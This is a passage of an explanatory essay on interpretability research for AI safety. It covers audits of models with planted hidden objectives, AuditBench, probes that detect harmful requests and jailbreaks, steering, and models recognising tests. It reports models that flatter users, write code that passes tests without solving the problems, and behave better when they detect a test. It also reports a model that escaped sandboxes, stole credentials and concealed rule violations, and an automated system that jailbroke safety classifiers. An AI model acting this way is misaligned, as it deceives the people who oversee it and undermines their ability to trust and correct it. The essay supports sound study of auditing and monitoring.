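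Five other features followed the same pattern less closely, and were active on 19–100% of the dialogues and at most 3% of the texts without the dialogue format. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have tied the biases to the assistant character, so that they were present in every conversation, whether or not they were relevant.

The team then suppressed the bias features and measured how often the biased behaviour still occurred:

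| Biased behaviour | Normal | Bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | About 48% | About 12% |
| Advising the user to call 911 after a list of law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Encouraging the user to vote, at the same point | 56% | 0% |

The chocolate bias worked differently. When asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but the bias features contributed only weakly in the attribution graph. Features for herbs and other ordinary ingredients promoted the word directly. Fine-tuning had trained the model to show this bias, and it seems to have become a learned response that no longer depended much on the general aim. Giving the bias features negative values still changed the answer to "vegetables".

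The researchers explaining this flaw had the advantages of already knowing which biases to look for and of using a transcoder trained on the documents that described them. Sheshadri and colleagues removed the second advantage in their replication on Llama 3.3 70B by using a public SAE that had never been trained on the invented documents. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's replies, they found one that was active wherever the model acted on a bias, such as when it quoted a country's population for no reason or wrote numbers with needless decimals.

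In the original Llama model, that feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so an auditor who read only a label based on such text might well have overlooked it. The researchers are unsure whether it would have helped a team to find the objective. The replication still strengthens the case for examining a model's internals, because the tricks with other roles revealed almost nothing about this version.

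Even so, the biases left traces in its outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that finds the tokens whose scores fine-tuning has changed. In a model that had the 52 biases and was trained to hide them, the method found tokens including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the biases. Several of the top tokens were "AI", which pointed to the common theme. The method needs the output scores, but it doesn't need an SAE or an explanation of the model's intermediate layers.

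### What a planted flaw can show about natural ones

When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they know what an audit should find, so they can count how often a method finds it. If they audit a model for natural flaws and find nothing, they can't tell whether they missed something. Sheshadri and colleagues planted flaws on a larger scale in AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. One model flatters the user, another favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

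An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools raised the success rate to 52–58% and worked without access to activations. They used another model to write many varied prompts, ran the audited model on them and returned the results.

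Tools that read or changed activations did less well, and their value depended on how the researchers had created the flaw. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned the flaw from documents and had only mild training against confessing, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points for models with the stronger form of that training, which penalised confessions directly. Steering the audited model towards honesty had the lowest success rate, at 22.3% overall. It led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

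SAEs did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs without an SAE and in 8 of 16 with one, after seeing features for AI governance and criticism of government. But activation oracles (models that answer questions about activations) raised the number of successful runs to 14, and two of the prompting tools raised it to 15.

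Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. AuditBench therefore measures a tool together with its user. A human expert, or a more capable agent than Haiku 4.5, might have learned more from the same features.

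Planted flaws also differ from natural ones. AuditBench's behaviours come from narrow fine-tuning, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. A flaw that develops gradually over a whole training run may be more diffuse. Success on planted flaws is therefore weak evidence of success on natural ones, and the internal tools' modest results on AuditBench are more discouraging than they appear, because the conditions probably favoured those tools. But natural flaws can also be easier to find, because models are rarely trained to conceal them, so ordinary conversations may be enough to reveal them.

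### Detecting harmful requests

A developer who already knows what to look for can also train a linear probe on labelled examples. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared such probes with SAEs on one safety task, detecting harmful requests from users. They expected SAEs to do well on new kinds of prompt, because a probe that used only a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

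The group deliberately made the task hard. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, texts meant to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Some harmless prompts contained harmful-looking text with an innocent instruction, such as counting the words. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and instructions that had not appeared in training.

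The measure was AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A linear probe on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

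Part of the reason is that the SAE discards relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations had an AUROC only about 0.002 lower on familiar types of prompt, but 0.048 lower on new ones. "Harmful intent" may also be a loose mixture of many concepts in the model rather than a single one. A linear probe can combine these concepts, but a short list of features can't. The group could not tell how much each explanation contributed, but it gave SAE research a lower priority partly because of these results.

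One harmful-intent task could be a bad fit for SAEs, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline was on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They asked whether adding SAE probes would help a practitioner who already had five standard methods. For each task, they chose the best method on one set of data and scored it on another, which prevents the common error of trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test.

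With plenty of data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for only 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then created conditions that should have favoured SAEs by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, or mislabelling up to half the examples. SAEs brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight datasets where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for instance by being in another language, ordinary linear probes usually did better. In a later post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers say that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they had found a strong enough method for comparison.

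### Probes as monitors

The linear probe's success matters as much for safety as the SAE's failure. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the probe worked, and expect that developers could already use such probes to monitor their most capable models with little extra computation. The model already computes the activations, so a probe adds only one multiplication and sum for each position it checks. They also mention work by Apollo Research in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did.

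A probe with a near-perfect AUROC on a test set can still raise mostly false alarms in practice, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches all of these but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Developers could still use such a probe to choose which conversations get a slower and more expensive check. Attackers also adapt, and a test with two unfamiliar jailbreaks can't cover everything they will try.

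### Steering against a prompt

If a feature stands for a concept, strengthening it should be a good way to bring that concept into a model's output. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this for 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took the concepts from the published labels of SAE features, so each was one that an SAE supposedly had. Another model rated every steered response from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read as fluent text ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

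$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so a method can't do well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" in answer to every question.

The benchmark also tested whether each method could detect the concept in a text. The table gives average scores:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
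| Instruction in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights. ReFT-r1, which the group introduced, learns one direction from examples and uses it for both detection and steering. The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it, and even this method beat the SAEs on both tasks.

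Poor labels explain much of the SAEs' low detection score. When the researchers ignored the labels and used 144 examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score did not improve. A direction that detects a concept well therefore does not necessarily steer the model toward it. Linear probes show this more clearly, since they were among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering.

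Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) partly defended SAEs in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled the features of Gemma 2 9B by matching them with users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. SAEs then came close to LoRA's published score, but remained below prompting. The comparison somewhat favours the SAEs, because the method needs labelled data, which SAEs are supposed to make unnecessary, and keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags, after removing features that seem unlikely to steer well. The result shows that some SAE features steer well, but an SAE may not have a good one for the concept a developer needs.

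Prompting has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Its win therefore has limited relevance to safety. A user can ask a model to mention baseball, but an auditor who suspects a model of hiding something can't rely on asking it to stop.

### When nobody knows what to look for

These comparisons all begin with a known concept, which *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues is the wrong test. In probing and steering, the researcher has to supply the concept, so nobody can train a probe for a property they haven't thought of. The paper argues that SAEs are more valuable for discovering concepts, for example when a health researcher wants to know what in a set of records predicts an illness.

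In the DeepMind project, an SAE helped researchers find a flaw in their data. When Smith and colleagues looked at which SAE features best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones, one of the strongest responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before comparing the SAE with a linear probe. The probe performed better, but some of its success came from the corrections the SAE had helped them make.

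The reply is valid but incomplete, because simpler methods can also make discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in datasets by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. On AuditBench, where the agent didn't know what it was looking for, it gained little overall from the SAE tool and found more with prompting tools. Individual discoveries show that SAEs can suggest the right hypothesis, but not yet that they do so more often than other methods given the same effort.

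### Changes of character after fine-tuning

Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can, as a side effect, make it misaligned much more broadly. In *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used SAEs to link this change to features for personas, the characters a model can take on. In the Anthropic paper *Persona vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues used directions for character traits to monitor and control those traits.

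This work is closer to practice than the hidden-objective experiment, because the narrow training data did not spell out the broad change. It also suggests that a developer could watch a few known directions during fine-tuning and notice a shift before finding a prompt that reveals it, which ordinary testing can't easily do. But this monitoring covers only traits that someone has already found a direction for.

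An alternative is to compare the whole model before and after fine-tuning. In work by Minder and colleagues, an AI agent that was given the differences in activations identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Kempf and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about more elaborate comparisons in *Simple LLM baselines are competitive for model diffing*.

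### Models that recognise a test

Safety tests are less informative if the model can tell it is being tested, since it might behave better than it does in ordinary use. A model may write that a scenario looks artificial, but it can also recognise a test without mentioning it, in which case only its activations would show that it had. Anthropic studied test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and has continued this work on later models.

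In the basic steering experiment, researchers find directions that represent "this is a test", suppress them and run the safety tests again. If the model behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour depended at least partly on recognising the test. In a later system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model), Anthropic applied this method to automated behavioural audits and to tests of deception, sycophancy and harmful actions by agents. It also estimated how often the model was aware of a test without saying so.

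Suppressing any strong direction can disturb a model, so a change in behaviour has to be larger than the change from suppressing unrelated directions. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model may still represent the idea of a test in other directions that the researchers missed. Still, researchers can use interpretability here to answer a question that they can't answer by prompting alone, because asking the model whether it is being tested draws its attention to the possibility.

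Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its system card, as quoted by an unofficial wiki page, jc-aiwiki's *claude mythos preview*, says internal analysis suggested that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. If that is roughly right, someone who read only the model's written output would overestimate how natural those tests seemed to it.

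### Internal evidence and the decision to release

The Mythos card also describes using SAEs to investigate misbehaviour. According to a third-party summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained an SAE about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find the features that influenced an output. These features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The same site's *Overview* reports that earlier versions of the model had escaped from sandboxes (closed test environments), stolen credentials and covered up rule violations. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active while this happened.

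The model's actions were visible without interpretability, but the features add evidence about why it took them. A model can break a rule by accident, and active features for avoiding suspicion make that explanation less likely. This evidence depends on how accurately the features are labeled. As with the deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a manipulation feature that is active while the model handles stolen credentials may partly reflect the subject of the text.

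Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. The system card attributes this decision to the model's large increase in capabilities. The *Overview* attributes it to the model's skill in cybersecurity, and adds that the model scored better than its predecessors on essentially every measure of safety and alignment. The internal findings helped to describe the model's rare misbehaviour, but neither document gives them as the reason for restricting access.

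## Can whole models be understood, and is that necessary?

Interpretability helped describe Mythos Preview's misbehaviour, but Amodei wants it to do much more. In his April 2025 essay, he expected examining models' internals to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models. Other researchers doubt such an examination can ever be complete, and some think the effort would be better spent elsewhere.

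### The bet on an "MRI for AI"

Amodei wrote that, on the field's current trajectory, he "would bet strongly" on a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5–10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. His best argument is the pace of progress. In the year before he wrote, researchers went from being unable to identify millions of concepts in a model or trace its steps to doing both. He also argued that some problems are hard to find from outside. Asking a model whether it deceives people is unreliable because a deceptive model could lie. Developers also have to discover jailbreaks one at a time, but understanding how jailbreaks work inside the model might let them block them all.

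He worried that the scan would come too late, since AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He therefore wanted more people to work on interpretability. He also supported controls on chip exports to China, which he hoped would give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use for interpretability. But he didn't want the law to require scans, because nobody could yet say what such a law should specify.

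His nearer goal for Anthropic was interpretability that could "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The Frontier Safety Roadmap that Anthropic (2026) updated on 19 October doesn't list this goal. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes a more modest one, set in February. By 1 October, the company's checks on new models were to use interpretability in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic had only moderate confidence in this part of the goal, and warned that applying the tools to a new model might take longer than the release schedule allowed.

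On 19 October Anthropic retired the broader alignment goal that contained this one, while it reconsiders which goals work best. It reported that all its recent system cards include evidence from interpretability. It had also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. Interpretability has therefore become a regular part of Anthropic's assessments, but this doesn't show that it detects most problems. To show that, the company would need to publish how often its methods miss problems and raise false alarms, and the roadmap gives neither figure.

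The other half of Amodei's worry looks more pressing now than when he wrote about it. The roadmap says that Anthropic's systems could plausibly fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027.

### What specialists agree is unsolved

In their January 2025 review of the field's open problems, Sharkey and colleagues report broad agreement that a central problem is still unsolved: how to divide a network into the right parts. Researchers have no satisfactory formal definition of a feature and don't know whether superposition is a correct theory or only a useful one. SAEs describe a model's activations, not the weights that implement its mechanisms. Parameter decomposition has since begun to address this gap in small models.

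The review also warns that the published circuits give a misleading impression of how hard the work is, because researchers picked tasks that were easy to define. Attempts on arbitrary tasks have been less successful. A circuit can also match a model's average behaviour on a task but describe individual examples poorly. Most research explains one token at a time, although many abilities take many steps.

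Sharkey and colleagues don't conclude that researchers should wait for these problems to be solved. Different purposes require different amounts of understanding. To monitor one behaviour, it may be enough to understand a few components on a narrow range of inputs, while a proof that a model is safe would have to cover the whole model. Much of the later dispute is about which of these purposes the field should pursue.

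### The case for full reverse engineering

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by one of the researchers behind OpenAI's weight-sparse models, defends the attempt to understand networks completely. It compares using partial tools to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which reveals little with each experiment and can give a wrong picture. A programmer who inspects the running program in a debugger often finds that several assumptions were false, including some they didn't know they had made. Like a print statement, a probe shows only what someone thought to look for. This limitation matters most when a model's behaviour fits two explanations equally well. For example, a model that behaves well might be doing so only until it has a chance to misbehave.

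The essay's second argument is that future AI will probably look very different from current models, so a fix that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning. People who know why a fix works can better predict what would break it.

A reader who replied to the essay added that partial methods have limits. If developers train a model until a warning signal disappears, the training may only have hidden the problem. Developers who understood the cause could try to correct it instead.

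The essay agrees that open-ended exploration produces a disproportionate share of breakthroughs in basic science, but also argues that the ambitious programme can measure its progress. In one test, researchers would use only a written explanation of each feature to predict when it is active. If the explanations were right, replacing the model's real activations with these predictions would not make the model worse. Another test, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

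Every current technique scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker versions. The essay presents this as an advantage, because it leaves plenty of room for measurable improvement. It also points to progress since 2022. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found that year in GPT-2 small contained 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in total. The circuits in weight-sparse models explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The new method has the easier task in this comparison, because it explains models that researchers trained to be simple, and the essay's suggestion that it will extend to existing models is only a guess.

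The next target is a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, from which researchers might learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2. The essay concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but argues that the attempt is worthwhile because the payoff would be very large.

### DeepMind's change of strategy

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to favour that bet. His team spent most of 2024 on SAEs and gave them a lower priority in March 2025. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk he gave that December, explains the team's broader change of approach. In the first half of 2024, the team worked on metrics such as how well SAEs reconstruct a model, but learned little about whether SAEs were useful. The researchers now start from something that would make advanced AI safer and look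 for a related "proxy task" they can measure on today's models. They still explore out of curiosity, but after about two weeks they check whether the results help with a proxy task.

Nanda's main example is Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model scored 0% on tests for misalignment because it could tell they were tests. Anthropic's researchers made the tests informative again by suppressing a direction in the model's activations. They found this direction by simply taking the difference between the activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" and those on one like "you are talking to a real user". According to Nanda, the long effort to reverse engineer networks contributed nothing to this fix.

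In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He used to think interpretability had a low chance of being hugely important, and now thinks it has a high chance of being moderately important. He doesn't want the field to shrink, and he still values SAEs for suggesting explanations that nobody had considered. In the audit of the model with a hidden objective, one team with an SAE worked so fast that its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work.

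He also expects developers to need explanations of particular incidents. For example, if a model puts a serious security flaw into the code that monitors it, the developer has to know whether the model was confused or meant to do it. The developer can investigate that without understanding everything about the model. Nanda's team investigated a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself and concluded that it was just confused.

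This approach relies on proxy tasks to stand in for future problems that nobody can study yet. A method can do well on a proxy task and still fail on the real problem, and nobody can design a proxy task for a failure they haven't imagined. Researchers pursuing the ambitious programme hope to overcome both limitations.

The two camps are closer in practice than in their slogans. One critic who replied to the OpenAI researcher's essay wanted most of its proposed research to continue, and objected mainly to promising something that is probably impossible. Anthropic's interpretability team says on its page that its early work mapped internal mechanisms, and that it now increasingly applies its methods to understanding how real models behave.

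### The case from complex systems

Hendrycks and Hiscott go further than Nanda in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), arguing that researchers have chosen the wrong level of description. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. People often can't explain even their own choices, such as why they took one parking space over the one beside it. A large model likewise consists of countless components with weak, non-linear connections, and its behaviour may not come from steps a person could follow.

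They also cite the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months on a single task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The components they found did worse when the task's format changed slightly, so other parts of the model must have been involved. In an earlier study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers used a different set of sentences.

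As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses those patterns. They point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests the overall organisation matters more than any single part. They would spend less on mechanistic work and plan on the assumption that it will fail.

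Hendrycks and Hiscott's examples are good evidence that researchers have announced mechanisms too early. Their claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" was already harsh in May 2025, two months after the hidden-objective audit. But the later success with Sonnet 4.5 doesn't do much to support reverse engineering, because a direction for "this is a test" is the kind of high-level pattern that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying.

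*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues against sceptics that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. It adds that biologists have not given up on understanding living things. Nanda also compares his field to biology, but to make the more modest point that biologists know a great deal about bacteria without claiming to understand everything that happens inside one.

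### Can an explanation be short enough to grasp?

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a paragraph of less than a kilobyte could capture the behaviour of a model with terabytes of weights. If it could, the model was probably far larger than it needed to be. Compression also discards rare cases, where many of the risks lie.

But few reverse engineers need the explanation to fit in a paragraph. Engineers understand large programs that none of them could recite, because they can look up the part they need. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would take about 5,600 years to read a terabyte of text. An explanation a thousand times shorter than the weights would take five to six years, or about a month if a team of 60 divided it up. The dispute is therefore about how far an explanation can be compressed between the full length of the weights and a single paragraph.

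The critic who replied to the OpenAI researcher's essay objects that looking things up isn't enough, because a person can't be sure of an answer about one part of a model without knowing that nothing elsewhere changes it. This is a practical problem in language models, where some components take over when others fail and some work against the correct output.

Another reader, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might explain every small region of the data and still have no explanation that covers all of it. Sharkey and colleagues cite a result compatible with this possibility. Replacing activations in GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions reduced its performance by 10% when the SAEs were trained on one narrow task, and by 40% when they were trained on general text.

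Some discoveries suggest that the right description of part of a model can be much shorter than the first one. Researchers first explained how Claude counts characters in terms of separate features, then replaced that account with a simpler one based on a curve. But a few such cases can't show whether descriptions of the rest of a model can be simplified in the same way.

An interpretable GPT-1 would support the reverse engineers' view if researchers could replace its activations with predictions from its written explanations and lose almost no accuracy, and if those explanations were much shorter than the weights. The result would instead support Hendrycks and Hiscott if every gain in accuracy made the explanation longer, until it was about as long as the weights.

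### Can partial understanding support a claim of safety?

Finding a problem takes much less understanding than ruling one out. Sharkey and colleagues think internal checks for dangerous tendencies are already feasible. Even a crude method that can't distinguish recognising deception from causing it would flag both, and an investigator could then look more closely.

At the other extreme, showing that nothing in a model would make it deliberately misbehave would require nearly complete knowledge of its parts and what they do. A narrower claim might be easier to support. If researchers could list every component, even rough labels might show that none relates to biological weapons, and that the model therefore probably can't explain how to make them. But the coverage figures show that researchers are far from a complete list. Mathematical proof is even further off. Researchers have proved limits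 on how accurately a one-layer transformer performs an artificial task, and even that was very difficult.

Nanda no longer expects anyone to understand a model so thoroughly that the unexplained part would be too small to contain deception. He doubts any other method could provide a guarantee either, just as nobody can guarantee that a particular person will never betray them. He wants developers to combine several imperfect checks.

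Combining checks helps more when they fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three checks misses 20% of dangerous models. If their failures are independent, only $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$ of dangerous models get past all three. If the same 20% get past every check because they share an ability, such as recognising a test, the figure stays at 20%. Internal methods are most useful if they still work when a model behaves well because it has recognised a test.

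There is some evidence from 2026 that written descriptions of a model's activations can reveal awareness the model doesn't mention. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the descriptions indicated that Claude was aware of being tested. In real conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data, the figure was below 1%. The descriptions also indicated awareness in tests where Claude almost never mentioned it. The gap between the two figures makes it unlikely that the descriptions simply indicate awareness at the same rate everywhere. But programming tasks differ from ordinary conversations in many other ways that could explain the gap, and there is no independent record of what the model had recognised to check the descriptions against.

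Anthropic's August 2026 report, as quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, defines misalignment by what a reasonable person "with full understanding of the situation" would object to, perhaps with the help of tools that may not exist yet. This definition includes computations that nobody can observe, so no current test can show that a model is free of misalignment. Anthropic claims less in a part of its roadmap dated February 2026. It says that its assessments and monitoring are enough to argue that the risk of catastrophic sabotage is very low, though not negligible. Partial evidence can support such a claim, but how strongly depends on miss rates that are mostly unknown.

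Nanda's side would have a stronger argument if internal checks repeatedly found naturally occurring flaws in models that had passed every behavioural test, and later evidence confirmed those flaws. The argument would be weaker if a model also passed the internal checks and then did what they were meant to detect. Probes may provide an early case. Nanda points out that attackers have had little chance to try to defeat probe-based monitors, so the monitors' good results so far come mostly from the laboratory.

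### Can AI systems do the interpreting?

Amodei expects a model to contain millions of interacting circuits, and an experienced researcher usually needs an hour or two to understand one attribution graph. Covering a whole model will therefore require automation. Language models already label features, but Sharkey and colleagues warned that the existing methods were inadequate and would not produce satisfactory explanations even if fully automated.

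The evidence from 2026 is still thin. Natural language autoencoders produce readable descriptions without a human labeller, but parts of these descriptions are false. On AuditBench, an AI agent gained little overall from tools that read or changed activations. *Automated interp Research Agenda*, published by a group at Oxford in January 2026, proposes systems that state explicit hypotheses about a model, test them, and predict the side effects of an intervention before a person approves it. The plan reports no results, but the group wants to use such systems to check whether chains of thought are faithful, predict which abilities will emerge during training, and map how abilities combine.

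A more impressive result comes from a related task, finding jailbreaks against the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons. In October 2026, the company reported comparing an automated system with the people who had entered its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such weaknesses. The two were compared on eight questions for each of three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months.

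The result doesn't carry over directly to interpretability. Researchers can check a jailbreak by trying it, but several incompatible explanations of a model can fit the same evidence. If an AI system produced thousands of plausible explanations a day, people would still have to choose between them. Automation would therefore make strict tests more valuable, whether those are the metrics the ambitious researchers want to improve or DeepMind's proxy tasks.

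Using an AI system to interpret a model also changes what "understanding" means. The critic of the ambitious essay took full human understanding to mean that a particular person can answer any question about a model without delegating it to another system. If an AI system reads the model and a person reads only its summary, the limits of human memory matter less, but the person has to trust the system that wrote the summary.

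The most useful evidence for automation would be an agent that explains many unfamiliar behaviours well enough for people to predict what the model does on new inputs and after new interventions. These predictions would have to be more accurate than those of human experts and of simple methods that don't look inside the model, and stay accurate as models grow. If more computing power produced more labels but no better predictions, the warning from Sharkey and colleagues would still hold.
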